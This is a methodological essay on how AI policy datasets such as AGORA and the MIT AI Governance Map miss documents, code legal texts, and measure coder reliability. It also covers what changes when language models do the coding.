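AGORA's staff look for documents themselves, so its gaps depend on where they look. When Arnold and colleagues described the dataset in July 2024, 140 of its 168 fully annotated documents (83%) were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. The team had deliberately started there, and by then it had collected every AI-related federal law and regulation within its scope enacted from 2020 to 2023. This was sensible, because a complete set for one government over four years allows fair comparisons within it, while a thin sample of the whole world allows hardly any.

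The tilt toward federal documents has eased since then but not disappeared. Hung and colleagues drew their 684 federal documents from a collection of slightly more than 1,000, so about two thirds of the collection was federal. The number of other documents has grown roughly tenfold, from 28 to 300 or more. This comparison is rough because Hung and colleagues' figure includes bills that never passed, while the 2024 figure covers only finished records. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, more than half of the AGORA documents used came from Congress. The non-federal documents come from states, cities, international organisations and other countries, with a particular focus on China, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Know more about AI policy*.

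The Emerging Technology Observatory aims to add all enacted and proposed federal laws and regulations since 2020, and all executive orders, to AGORA within a few months. It collects everything else "ad hoc" and warns in AGORA's documentation that the result is "not necessarily comprehensive or representative". Analysts can therefore use AGORA to study how federal AI law changed between 2021 and 2025, but not to determine whether Texas or Brazil did more to govern AI.

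Datasets also miss policies because staff add some of them late. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026) lists some of the 67 documents that staff added in the four months to June 2026, including a White House order issued on 2 June, an Arkansas law enacted in April 2025 and Ghana's national AI strategy, dated October 2023. A comparison of Ghana and the United States made with this dataset at the end of 2025 would have missed the Ghanaian strategy. Such a dataset will usually overstate the American share of policies in the most recent years, because staff add the foreign documents late.

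Sixty-seven documents in four months is about 17 a month. At that pace, the staff would need about six years to add the 1,208 state bills that MultiState counted for 2025, even if they added nothing else. Arnold and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that careful screening and annotation limited how much they could process. A larger team should help. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Expanded AGORA Collaboration* reports that teams from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University are joining Georgetown and Purdue to widen coverage and develop faster methods.

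A missing document can do more damage when software reads the dataset, because a person who finds no row for a law may look elsewhere. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* tests a system that searches AGORA for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. Some of the 300 test questions concerned policies that AGORA did not yet have, including one about a section of the US defence act for 2026. For these questions, the search often returned related but older documents, and the model treated them as evidence and gave confident wrong answers.

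Training the search component on AGORA's material made this worse in some cases. The trained component was better at putting a relevant passage near the top of its results, but the accuracy score of the final answers fell from 0.605 to 0.580. GPT-5.4, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 0.777 without access to AGORA or the web. The comparison is unfair to the smaller model, but it suggests that an incomplete archive can be a poor source for recent policy.

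### Policies in other languages

Staff also have to be able to read what they find. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (Ford, Rane and Leavy, 2026) describes a similar question-answering system built from 242 documents covering 68 jurisdictions. Forty-five of these jurisdictions have one document each, and the other 23 account for the remaining 197.

| Region | Jurisdictions | Documents | Documents per jurisdiction |
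|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 4 | 95 | 23.8 |
| Asia | 17 | 67 | 3.9 |
| Europe | 23 | 48 | 2.1 |
| South America | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Oceania | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| International bodies | 7 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Africa | 11 | 13 | 1.2 |

The collection is mostly in English, with 47 documents in their original language. Ford and colleagues argue that we should expect to see single documents, because most countries need only one or two main documents on AI. That may be true of many European Union members, whose main AI law is the EU's own. But the collection is not enough to confirm this, because a country with one policy and a country with ten, only one of them in English, both get one row.

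Translation probably also affects which policies appear in the datasets. Governments want foreign investors and diplomats to read their national strategies, so they have more reason to translate those than a ministry's instructions to hospitals. If so, a dataset that depends on English texts will make many countries seem to govern AI mainly through strategies.

Thin coverage made the system worse at comparing jurisdictions, which is what most users of a global dataset want to do. Its answers averaged 0.92 for questions about a single jurisdiction and 0.75 for comparisons, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they addressed the question. Several of the failed comparisons involved African and South American jurisdictions with few documents. Missing documents did not cause every failure, however. When asked to compare the AI strategies of Egypt and India, the system described Egypt's and found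 little about India's, although the collection had two Indian documents. Ford and colleagues attribute that failure to the search method.

The difficulty remains when a dataset covers fewer places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) codes AI rules in only 20 jurisdictions, yet it lists uneven language skills within the research team among its limitations. Its framework counts duties to report an AI incident only if the incident did real harm, so it leaves out duties to report near misses, incidents that almost did harm. A blank in the data can therefore mean either that a jurisdiction has no reporting duty or that its duty fell outside the framework.

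Most trackers use only two values for each country and type of policy, so they don't distinguish a search that found nothing from no search at all. With little extra work, tracker makers could use three values to record that staff found a policy, searched and found none, or did not search. They could also list the languages and official sources they searched. Users could then leave unsearched countries out of a comparison, whereas many will now count them as having no policy.

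### Policies under another name

Searching by keyword is faster than reading, but it misses documents that use other words. In Aaronson's audit, a search of the OECD's initiatives for titles containing "trust", "responsible", "inclusive" or "ethical" found 41. The OECD had filed 170 under its theme of values for trustworthy AI, including Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is about responsible AI but has none of the four words in its title. Even if all 41 were among the 170, the title search would have found less than a quarter of them.

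On 29 September 2026 the US government created a much larger problem of this kind. The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The change covers agencies' websites, reports, policy papers and other official messages (Free Press Journal, *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The legal definitions in existing statutes stay the same for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*, IAPP), but they may change soon, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

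Suppose federal agencies publish 100 documents on AI every quarter, and a tracker's saved search for "artificial intelligence" finds them all. After the order, 60 of the 100 use the new term, but 25 of those 60 still quote a statute that contains the old one. The search now finds 65 documents: the 40 that still use the old term and the 25 that quote the statute. A chart of the results would show federal activity falling by 35% in the last quarter of 2026, although the agencies published as many documents as before.

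Datasets that search the Federal Register and agency websites are most at risk. Stanford's AI Index counts laws passed by legislatures, which the order does not bind, so its figures should remain reliable unless Congress also adopts the new term. AGORA's scope rule is also fairly safe because Arnold and colleagues tell screeners that a document can qualify without the words "artificial intelligence" if it deals with machine learning or automated decisions. But screeners can apply this rule only to documents that reach them, and some of those come from saved searches.

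Adding the new words to the search is necessary but brings in false matches. "SI" also stands for the International System of Units, which appears in many technical regulations. "Superintelligence" already meant a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, so a search for it will mix ordinary software policy with documents about that idea. The changeover is also incomplete. On 6 December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI". For at least the next year, trackers will need to run both searches and remove the false matches by hand. They should also publish the date they changed the search, so that users can tell a change in method from a change in policy.

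### Acts that leave no text

Some interventions have no public text for a dataset to include. The White House order that AGORA added in June 2026 directs officials to set up a voluntary framework through which developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

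A dataset of texts will contain the order but may contain nothing about the rest. Export control law is general law, which AGORA's scope rule excludes. An instruction from the Commerce Department to a single company could enter AGORA as an agency document of major interest, but only if somebody published it. A request that a company agrees to follow may exist only as a phone call. A coder will rightly code the June order as voluntary, and an analyst who counts codes will then conclude that the federal government had no means of keeping a finished model off the market that month, although it had just done so for 19 days.

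AGORA leaves out all unwritten governance and much that is informal. Arnold and colleagues warned in 2024 that this could distort the picture most where unwritten rules and power take the place of formal codes. This is another form of coverage bias between countries, since the dataset will understate AI governance most where governments rely heavily on private pressure.

To record acts like the June withdrawal, a tracker would need rows for events as well as documents. Each event row would list who acted, against whom, when, and the source. Digital Policy Alert already logs events such as the introduction of a bill, though these usually have an official text. The source for an informal act would often be a news report, so the tracker would tend to miss acts that reporters did not cover.

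### Estimating how many are missing

Comparing two trackers can help researchers estimate how many policies are missing, which they can't do from one tracker alone. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose tracker A lists 60 policies, tracker B lists 50, and 30 appear in both. B has found 30 of A's 60, or half. If B finds half of all policies, and not only half of A's, then its 50 policies are half of the total, which must be 100. In general, the estimate is the size of A times the size of B, divided by the overlap:

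60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the trackers list 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different policies, so about 20 are in neither.

The estimate works only if a policy's presence in A makes it no more likely to appear in B. Copying breaks this condition. Suppose there are 100 policies, and B's staff go through A's list and add 20 entries they had missed. B now has 70 policies, 50 of which are among A's 60, so the estimate becomes 60 × 70 / 50 = 84. The two trackers still list 80 different policies between them, so the estimated number missing from both falls from 20 to 4, although nobody has found a new policy. If B copies everything in A, the estimate is exactly 80 and nothing seems to be missing.

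Trackers use one another as sources. Arnold and colleagues list the IAPP's global tracker and the OECD's observatory among the places where AGORA's staff look for candidates. This is a good way to make a tracker more complete, but it means that a large overlap between AGORA and either source is weak evidence that both have found nearly everything. Estimating the number of missing policies from the overlap between AGORA and the MIT AI Governance Map would always give zero, because the Map consists of AGORA's documents.

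Trackers can also miss the same policies without copying, because some policies are harder for everyone to find. Suppose 50 of the 100 policies are prominent and in English, and the other 50 are obscure. Each tracker independently finds 80% of the prominent ones and 20% of the obscure ones, so it lists 40 + 10 = 50 policies. On average, the two lists share 32 prominent policies and 2 obscure ones, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. The trackers list 66 policies between them, so users would think about 8 were missing, when 34 are.

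The remedy is to estimate each group separately. The formula gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 for the prominent policies and 10 × 10 / 2 = 50 for the obscure ones, which adds up to the correct 100. But the estimate is less reliable for the obscure policies, which users most need to know about, because it depends on an overlap of only two documents. If the overlap had by chance been one, the estimate would have been 100, and if it had been four, the estimate would have been 25.

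Differences in scope cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. Future of Privacy Forum's list of 2025 state laws and MultiState's list of laws with private-sector duties contain 16 and 26 signed laws, with 12 in common. The formula gives 16 × 26 / 12, or about 35 laws, which would mean that both lists missed five. But much of the difference between the lists comes from the organisations' different inclusion criteria, and the formula counts laws that an organisation deliberately left out as laws it failed to find. Before using the method, a researcher has to apply one scope rule to both lists and define what counts as one case.

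A direct check would be more reliable. A researcher could read a full month of a country's official gazette and see what share of the AI-related documents each tracker includes. This is laborious, but a few such samples for a dozen countries would give coverage rates for correcting comparisons. With rates of 90% and 40%, the counts of 90 and 60 in the first example become 90/0.9 = 100 and 60/0.4 = 150.

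### What conflict researchers did about reporting bias

Political scientists who study war have worked on this problem for longer. Many of their datasets draw on news reports of violent events, such as battles and bombings. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach used such data in 2013 to argue that mobile phone coverage increased political violence in Africa by helping armed groups organise. But phones also help journalists learn about attacks, so violence might only be reported more often in places with phone coverage.

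Nils Weidmann examined this possibility in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2016) by comparing media reports of events in Afghanistan with US military records, which do not depend on journalists. Events in areas with phone coverage were more likely to reach the media. This matters more than a general shortage of reports would, because phone coverage was the cause under study and also affected whether an event entered the data.

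Most countries have no second set of records like the military's, so Weidmann also proposed a test that needs only the media data. Journalists seldom overlook an attack that kills dozens, though they may overlook one that injures a single person. If the estimated effect of phones on violence shrinks when the researcher keeps only the deadlier events, reporting probably produced part of it. In the African data, the test suggested that reporting accounted for much of the apparent effect.

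In AI policy, the equivalent of phone coverage is a searchable government website, preferably in English. Suppose a researcher finds that countries with such websites have 30 AI policies each on average and countries without them have 10, and concludes that open governments regulate AI more. To apply Weidmann's test, the researcher would repeat the comparison with national statutes only, since trackers rarely miss a statute on AI. If both groups average three statutes, the websites probably explain much of the gap. If countries with the websites average three and the others average one, the difference is more likely to be real. The test is not conclusive, because open governments might pass as many statutes as others and still write more guidance.

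Conflict researchers have also tried to widen their sources. ACLED, a large dataset of political violence and protest, supplements international press reports with reports from local organisations and local-language media. It names the sources for each event, so users can check whether a result depends on one type of source. AI policy trackers could allow the same check by recording how staff found each document, whether through an official gazette, a keyword search, a government's own report or another tracker. This would also make overlap estimates more credible, because researchers could first remove entries copied from other trackers.

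Adding a source to a dataset of violent events raises the number of recorded events, whether or not violence has increased. AGORA's users should expect a similar effect as the teams from MIT and Carnegie Mellon begin to add documents. A jump in the number of state or foreign policies could then reflect the extra staff as much as any change in what governments are doing.

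## How is a legal text turned into codes, and do human coders agree?

Once a document has passed AGORA's screening, people answer 77 yes-or-no questions about its text, such as whether it governs bias in AI systems, addresses physical harm, or covers transport. Each question is one code, and the codebook groups the codes under five headings: risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance, and sectors.

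The codebook defines most of the codes and adds sample passages and keywords for the harder ones. The sample for "bias" is a rule that bars employers from using a hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and the keywords include "fairness" and "unequal". Keywords are only hints, because Arnold and colleagues tell annotators to consider only operative text, meaning text with practical effect, and to stick to what it states or directly implies. A preamble about fairness therefore gets no code. In May 2024 the median document had 8 codes, one had 43, and at least one had none.

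AGORA's annotators now usually code a document segment by segment, and the document receives every code that any of its segments has. This lets users see which passage justifies a code, but it also makes longer documents more likely to receive a wrong one. If an annotator mistakenly gives a code to 1% of segments, a document with 5 segments has a 5% chance of receiving that code by mistake, and one with 60 segments has a 45% chance. A researcher who finds that longer laws address more risks should check how many of the extra codes were assigned to only one segment.

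According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, annotators code each segment on its own, without following cross-references. A segment that punishes violations "as provided in section 9" would get no code for fines, even if section 9 sets a fine. The document would still get the code from section 9, so counting fines by document is safer than counting them by segment.

### What a validator adds

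A validator then reviews the annotator's codes, and AGORA's leadership settles any disagreements the two can't resolve. Annotators take turns in the two roles so that one unusually strict person doesn't validate everything.

Having a validator review the annotator's codes improves the record, but it doesn't measure how good the coding is, because the validator starts from the annotator's answer. Suppose ten codes apply to a law, and any careful reader finds eight of them. Two people who code the law independently will share 6.4 codes on average, and each will have 1.6 that the other lacks. From those disagreements, the project's managers can work out that coders miss about a fifth of the codes that apply. If a validator instead takes the annotator's eight codes, agrees with them and adds a ninth, the list is better than either person's alone, but nobody can tell from the finished record how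 many codes the annotator missed. If the validator adds nothing, the list may be complete, or the validator may have trusted it.

A project can combine independent coding with discussion. *From Disagreement to Data* describes software that has two people label the same texts separately, then discuss their disagreements by chat and revise their labels if they wish. Experts decide any remaining disagreements, and the software stores every step. AGORA could do this for a sample of its documents. A tenth of them would now be about 100, nearly five times as many as in its only published reliability test.

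### The 2024 reliability test

For that test, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two annotator–validator pairs that shared no members, so each document received two complete sets of 77 codes. The design was good because it compared finished records, which are what users see. They reported "Guilford's g" as 91.4, with the lowest code at 71.4, and "Gwet's AC1" as 0.83, with the lowest code at 0.43. They concluded that agreement varied between codes but was "generally substantial".

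The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, Po, the share of documents on which two coders give the same answer. Two people who answered yes or no by tossing coins would agree half the time, so J. W. Holley and J. P. Guilford proposed an index, G, that puts coin-tossing at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

G = 2Po − 1

AC1 is a newer measure that Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed for codes that are very rare or very common. It subtracts an estimate of chance agreement, Pe:

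AC1 = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Pe = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of yes answers, averaged over the two coders. Pe reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half, and AC1 then equals G. For any other p, Pe is smaller, so AC1 is higher than G unless agreement is perfect, when both are 1. With two coders and a yes-or-no code, AC1 is therefore never lower than G.

The published figures break this rule, because the reported AC1 of 0.83 is lower than the reported G of 0.914. The figure called "Guilford's g" is almost certainly raw agreement, and the figure called "Gwet's AC1" is almost certainly G. If raw agreement is 0.914, then G is 2 × 0.914 − 1 ≈ 0.83, which matches the figure labelled AC1. The code with the lowest agreement fits too, since agreement on 15 of 21 documents gives a raw agreement of 0.714 and a G of 0.43. The version in the conference proceedings has the same labels.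 The error makes AGORA look slightly worse than it should, because the true AC1 must be at least 0.83 and is probably higher.

Raw agreement of 91.4% still makes the coding look more consistent than it was, because most answers were "no". The average AGORA document had 10.2 of the 77 codes, or 13%, and two pairs that assigned codes at random at that rate would agree on at least 77% of the answers. Counting disagreements is more informative. The test had 21 × 77 = 1,617 answers, and 8.6% of them is 139, or between six and seven disagreements per document. If the test documents had the usual 10.2 codes each, the two pairs shared about seven codes per document and disagreed on another six or seven, so they agreed on only about half of the codes that either pair used. If the test documents had 15 codes each, the share would be nearer two thirds.

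Twenty-one documents are also too few to judge agreement on a single code. If the pairs agreed on a code in 19 of the 21 documents, their agreement rate across the whole collection could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 97%. Rare codes are even harder to judge, because a code that applies to one document in 50 has a 65% chance of applying to none of the 21. If both pairs then correctly answer "no" every time, their agreement is perfect, but it doesn't show whether they would agree on a document where the code applies. Arnold and colleagues report only the overall figure and the range, so users can't tell which code the pairs disagreed on six times.

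All 21 documents had passed screening, so the test doesn't measure whether two screeners would admit the same documents. Arnold and colleagues hoped to add a second screener if they could afford it. The teams from MIT and Carnegie Mellon joined after the test, and AGORA's documentation includes no newer one.

### One rare code in 21 documents

Suppose two coders look for one rare provision in 21 documents. Both find it in one document, and neither finds it in 18. In the remaining two documents, each coder finds it in a different one.

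| Measure | Chance agreement that it subtracts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, Po | None | 0.90 |
| G | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Kappa, the most widely used of these measures, has the same form as AC1 but estimates chance agreement differently. It assumes that the coders might have guessed every answer, each saying yes at their own usual rate. Each coder said yes to 2 of the 21 documents, so by guessing they would agree on (2/21)² + (19/21)² = 83% of them. Kappa therefore counts only agreement above 83%, and the coders achieved less than half of what was possible above that level. Gwet instead assumes that coders guess on only some of the documents and that lopsided answers are a sign of little guessing, so AC1 puts chance agreement at only 17%.

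Gwet's case against kappa and similar measures rests partly on a table of 125 people whom two raters sort into "plus" and "minus". The raters agree on 118 people (94%), all of them "plus". One rater labels two people "minus" and the other labels five, but they never give that label to the same person. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03 for this table, while AC1, Gwet's alternative, is 0.94. Gwet calls the low pi a paradox because raters who agree so often ought to score well, but it is a useful warning to anyone who wants to find the "minus" people.

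The right measure of agreement therefore depends on how the dataset will be used. A lawyer who filters AGORA for a rare provision needs to know how often a second coder would confirm the first coder's yes. In the example with 21 documents, the second coder does so half the time, despite the high scores in the table.

A researcher who wants to know how common the provision is can tolerate disagreements if they cancel out. Both coders in the example found two documents, so their totals match even though their lists share only one. If both disagreements had gone the same way, one coder would have found three documents and the other one. Raw agreement, G and AC1 would have been the same, and kappa would have risen slightly to 0.46. No single statistic covers both uses, so trackers should publish the four counts behind each code: both yes, both no, and the two kinds of disagreement.

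Verbal labels add to the confusion. On J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch's popular scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". They admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. Researchers often apply the scale to AC1 as well, which *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls inappropriate. Agreement between the coders in the example is "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. In real data, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* found a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder.

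### Agreement and correctness

AGORA's "transportation" code, like the "evaluation" code on Utah's chatbot law, can be reliable and still mislead, because its definition includes mobile robots in warehouses. Annotators who follow the codebook will all apply the code to a law on warehouse robots, so they will agree perfectly. But a researcher who uses the code to count rules on self-driving cars will count that law too. Users have to read the definition and some of the coded passages to notice this validity problem.

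Some researchers also check the cases on which coders agree, which can catch mistakes that both coders made. For *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people can interrupt AI agents, Perez (2026) used two coders and a fixed procedure for settling their disagreements, then audited a sample of the agreed cases and corrected the coding where Perez's own judgement differed. Each correction replaces two people's reading with one person's, so it helps that Perez documented a reason for every contested value.

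Even careful coders can disagree. For *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), annotators labelled the types of argument in 272 court decisions. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of coders, and only half of the categories reached the study's minimum of 0.667. In most disagreements there were good grounds for either label, so an arbiter chose between them.

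Disagreement can be just as large when trained lawyers judge AI law. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts rated excerpts about AI systems from 1 to 5 for how likely the systems were to comply with the EU's AI Act. Their alpha was 0.651. In the worst case, a credit-scoring system, the three experts gave 1, 5 and 5. The average, 3.7, suggests mild confidence that the system complies, although no expert gave it a 3 or a 4. A dataset that stores only the average hides their disagreement about what the law requires.

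Better instructions can help coders agree. The four people who coded court opinions for *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) agreed more after the team gave them a decision chart that broke each choice into guided questions. With a similar chart for AGORA's "evaluation" code, annotators could decide whether a document requires testing or only encourages it, and record the two cases separately. However, simpler instructions don't always improve validity. If annotators had to apply "evaluation" whenever the word "test" appeared, they would agree almost perfectly, but the code would be less valid.

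### Several experts for each question

Political scientists who measure democracy face disagreements that are harder to settle, because they have no single text to reread. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg rates 182 countries. More than 5,000 experts have contributed to the ratings, according to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026). Research assistants record plain facts, and about five experts per country and year independently answer the questions that call for judgement.

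One of these questions asks how far a country is free from political killings. The scale runs from 0, where the state kills opponents systematically and top leaders typically approve, to 4, where there are no such killings. Experts can't look up the answer because many governments hide what they do. The levels in between are also open to interpretation, so one expert may say "somewhat" where another would say "mostly" (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, 2026).

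Their statistical model assumes that each country has a true level of freedom, z, on a continuous scale. An expert perceives z with some error, e, and turns the perception into an answer by using personal cut-off points, τ. The expert gives answer k if

τ(k−1) < z + e ≤ τ(k)

Suppose z is 1.0 and both experts perceive it correctly. Bob answers "mostly respected" (3) for anything above 0.8, while Mary gives that answer only above 1.2 and otherwise answers "somewhat respected" (2). Averaging their answers would do little harm if both rated every country, but most V-Dem experts rate only one. If Mary rates one country and Bob rates another with the same level of killings, Bob's country will look freer.

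V-Dem's researchers estimate the true levels, the cut-offs and the size of each expert's typical errors together, and they give less weight to experts who make larger errors. To compare cut-offs, they need different experts to rate the same cases. They get this overlap from experts who rate several countries and from *anchoring vignettes*, descriptions of hypothetical cases. If Bob and Mary read the same vignette and Bob rates it higher, the difference can't come from the facts of the case. The published dataset includes a best estimate and an uncertainty range for each country.

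Such a model can also introduce errors that no coder made. Pemstein and colleagues tried a version that assumed each year would resemble the one before. Every expert had put Germany in the lowest category for political killings during the Holocaust, but its high postwar scores pulled up the model's estimates for the Holocaust years. The researchers therefore abandoned the assumption.

Pemstein and colleagues also warn that experts tend to judge whole periods at once, and V-Dem's coding software lets them drag one answer across many years. Ten identical answers from one expert may therefore reflect a single judgement, and any error in it would be repeated in all ten. The same problem can arise in AI policy datasets when states copy bills. An annotator who decides how to code a model bill on deepfakes will probably code 20 states' versions the same way, so the 20 rows contain little more evidence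 about the coding than one row would.

AGORA doesn't need all of V-Dem's procedures, because its annotators answer yes-or-no questions about a text that anyone can reread, and the segment codes show which passage an answer rests on. V-Dem's experts, as Maerz of the University of Melbourne points out, don't record the facts behind their scores. But AGORA could easily borrow V-Dem's vignettes, which would be useful because four universities will share the work. Each team could code the same 20 invented provisions, including one that requires an audit, one that encourages audits and one that offers a legal defence to companies that carry them out. If one team applied "evaluation" to all three and another only to the first, users would know that an apparent difference between the documents the two teams had coded might come from how the teams code.

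### When standards change over time

Experts may also change their cut-offs over time, a possibility political scientists debated in *PS: Political Science & Politics* in April 2024. V-Dem, Freedom House and other raters had recorded a worldwide decline in democracy. But Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), used indicators that need little judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

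Little and Meng considered two explanations for the gap. Leaders may have learned to weaken democracy in ways that such indicators miss, or the experts may have become stricter because the news was full of warnings about democratic decline. They thought the experts' bias probably explained part of the gap, though they couldn't rule out a decline that only human judgement would detect.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, written largely by members of the V-Dem team, that the conclusion depends on how one defines and measures democracy. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Yana Gorokhovskaia (2024) of Freedom House objected to the suggestion that a media echo chamber in the United States might be swaying coders, pointing to who Freedom House's analysts are. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*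 used observable indicators to predict expert scores and found no change or at most a modest decline in the average level of democracy. This supports Little and Meng on the global average but can't rule out subtler damage, which observable indicators by definition miss. In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) noted that everyone in the debate accepts that democracy is eroding in at least some countries.

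The dispute is hard to settle because both explanations predict falling expert scores and steady counts. Asking today's experts to rate the 1990s again does not help much, since they know what happened next.

The same drift could easily occur in AI policy. Suppose 100 AI laws pass in 2023 and another 100 in 2026, and in each year 20 of them require companies to test their systems and 20 more only encourage it. Annotators in 2023 apply the code "evaluation" only to the laws that require testing. By 2026, after three years of public debate about audits, they also apply it to the laws that only encourage testing. The number of laws coded "evaluation" would double from 20 to 40, although the mix of laws was the same. An ordinary reliability test would not detect the change, because two annotators working in the same year would agree perfectly.

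AGORA's early records are the most likely to have this problem. Arnold and colleagues developed the codes for governance strategies over the first several months of annotation and have revised the taxonomy since, so some early documents may carry codes from older definitions unless someone recoded them. Records also change as annotators and validators work through them. V-Dem has a similar problem because experts join, leave and revise their past ratings, and V-Dem's *Download the data* warns users against comparing index values from different releases. AGORA's users should likewise measure trends within one release, using only validated records.

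Trackers of legal texts can test for drift far more easily than V-Dem can, because the text of a 2023 law is the same today. A project could take 100 documents it coded in 2023, remove the dates, mix them with recent ones and have current annotators code them all. If the annotators apply "evaluation" to 40 of the old documents, up from 20 in 2023, the coding standard has changed, and the project should recode its older records before using them to measure trends.

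## What changes when a language model does the coding?

When a tracker's codebook changes, people may need months to recode a thousand documents. A language model can do it in a day and apply the same instructions to every document. The speed matters because legislatures introduce AI bills far faster than staff can code them. But a model can also repeat one mistake across the whole dataset, whereas the mistakes of several people partly cancel out.

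### The MIT AI Governance Map

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses a model to recode AGORA's documents, began with a pilot. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot as joint work with Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the parent of the Emerging Technology Observatory. According to CSET, the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to code more than 950 documents. The total had passed 1,000 by April 2026, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

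In the April report *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a language model scores how well each document covers each of 24 risks, from privacy breaches to the concentration of power, on a three-point scale of no, minimal or good coverage. According to a summary in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, the team dropped an earlier five-point scale because it was less reliable, and rewrote its instructions to make the model less overconfident.

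Six documents are enough to rule out a very poor model but too few to measure how well a good one performs. If 10% of documents cover a risk, there is a 53% chance that none of the six does. According to the Map's page, the team has evaluated the method for reliability and a systematic validation study is under way. The page doesn't report how often the model agreed with the reviewers, so its readers know less about these codes than about AGORA's own, for which the results of the 2024 test are at least available, though mislabelled.

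The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to find coverage wherever a document uses governance-related language. This bias most distorts the code for "governance failure", the risk that rules and oversight don't keep up with AI, because nearly every AGORA document sets up some rule, office or report. A bill that creates a risk management office governs AI, but it addresses governance failure only if it deals with weak oversight. According to learnbydoingwithsteven, broad terms such as "risk management" lead the model to apply the code too often.

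An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's results included a note that the model did not understand "governance failure" well enough to support the conclusion that it was among the most covered risks. The current version again lists governance failure among the five most covered risks, without the note. The rewritten instructions may have fixed part of the problem, but the page still has a general warning about governance language, which applies to this code more than to any other.

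Because this bias overstates coverage, the Map is more trustworthy about neglected risks than about popular ones. AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, and the devaluation of human work had the least coverage in the pilot and still do. These risks probably do get little coverage, at least in a collection of mostly US federal documents.

For sectors, the model may instead undercount. The same newsletter reports that the model depends heavily on explicit sector terms, so it could miss a rule on automated decisions that binds banks without naming them. Such omissions would widen the gap that Hung and colleagues found for finance.

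The project could run a much larger test without any new coding. AGORA's annotators have already coded the same texts by hand, and the two codebooks overlap on subjects such as bias. The definitions differ, so some mismatches would not be errors. But a comparison on hundreds of documents would show which codes the model overuses, and whether it overuses them more in some kinds of document than others.

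### Five models, ten policy documents

The choice of model can matter as much as the instructions. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, tested this at the Japan AI Safety Institute with a *crosswalk*, which compares two documents under shared headings. They compared the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with nine other documents, including South Korea's AI law and a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Five models, given the same instructions, scored each pair under 15 headings, such as safety testing and data quality, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). The scores differed substantially between models, especially on the labelling and tracing of AI-generated content.

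Three AI safety researchers then scored two of the pairs by hand. On average, the models' scores differed from theirs by between one and two points. A two-point error turns "partial overlap" into "slight overlap" or "nearly identical".

Semitsu and colleagues describe the agreement among the three researchers as high, which slightly overstates it. The standard deviation was above 1 in 8 of the 30 sets of scores, and the researchers scored one comparison of international cooperation 4, 5 and 2. They had also read a model's summaries before scoring, which probably made their scores more alike. Part of the gap between people and models may therefore come from a vague scale. Even so, switching models changed the scores more than switching researchers did.

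The experiment probably understates how much the choice of model affects the results. ChatGPT-5.2 extracted the activities from all ten documents, so the five models all compared the same lists. Their results would probably have differed more if each model had also done its own extraction.

Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models, for instance by majority vote, and having people review the drafts. Voting removes mistakes that the models make independently, but not mistakes they share. If most models mistake governance vocabulary for coverage of a topic, the majority vote will too.

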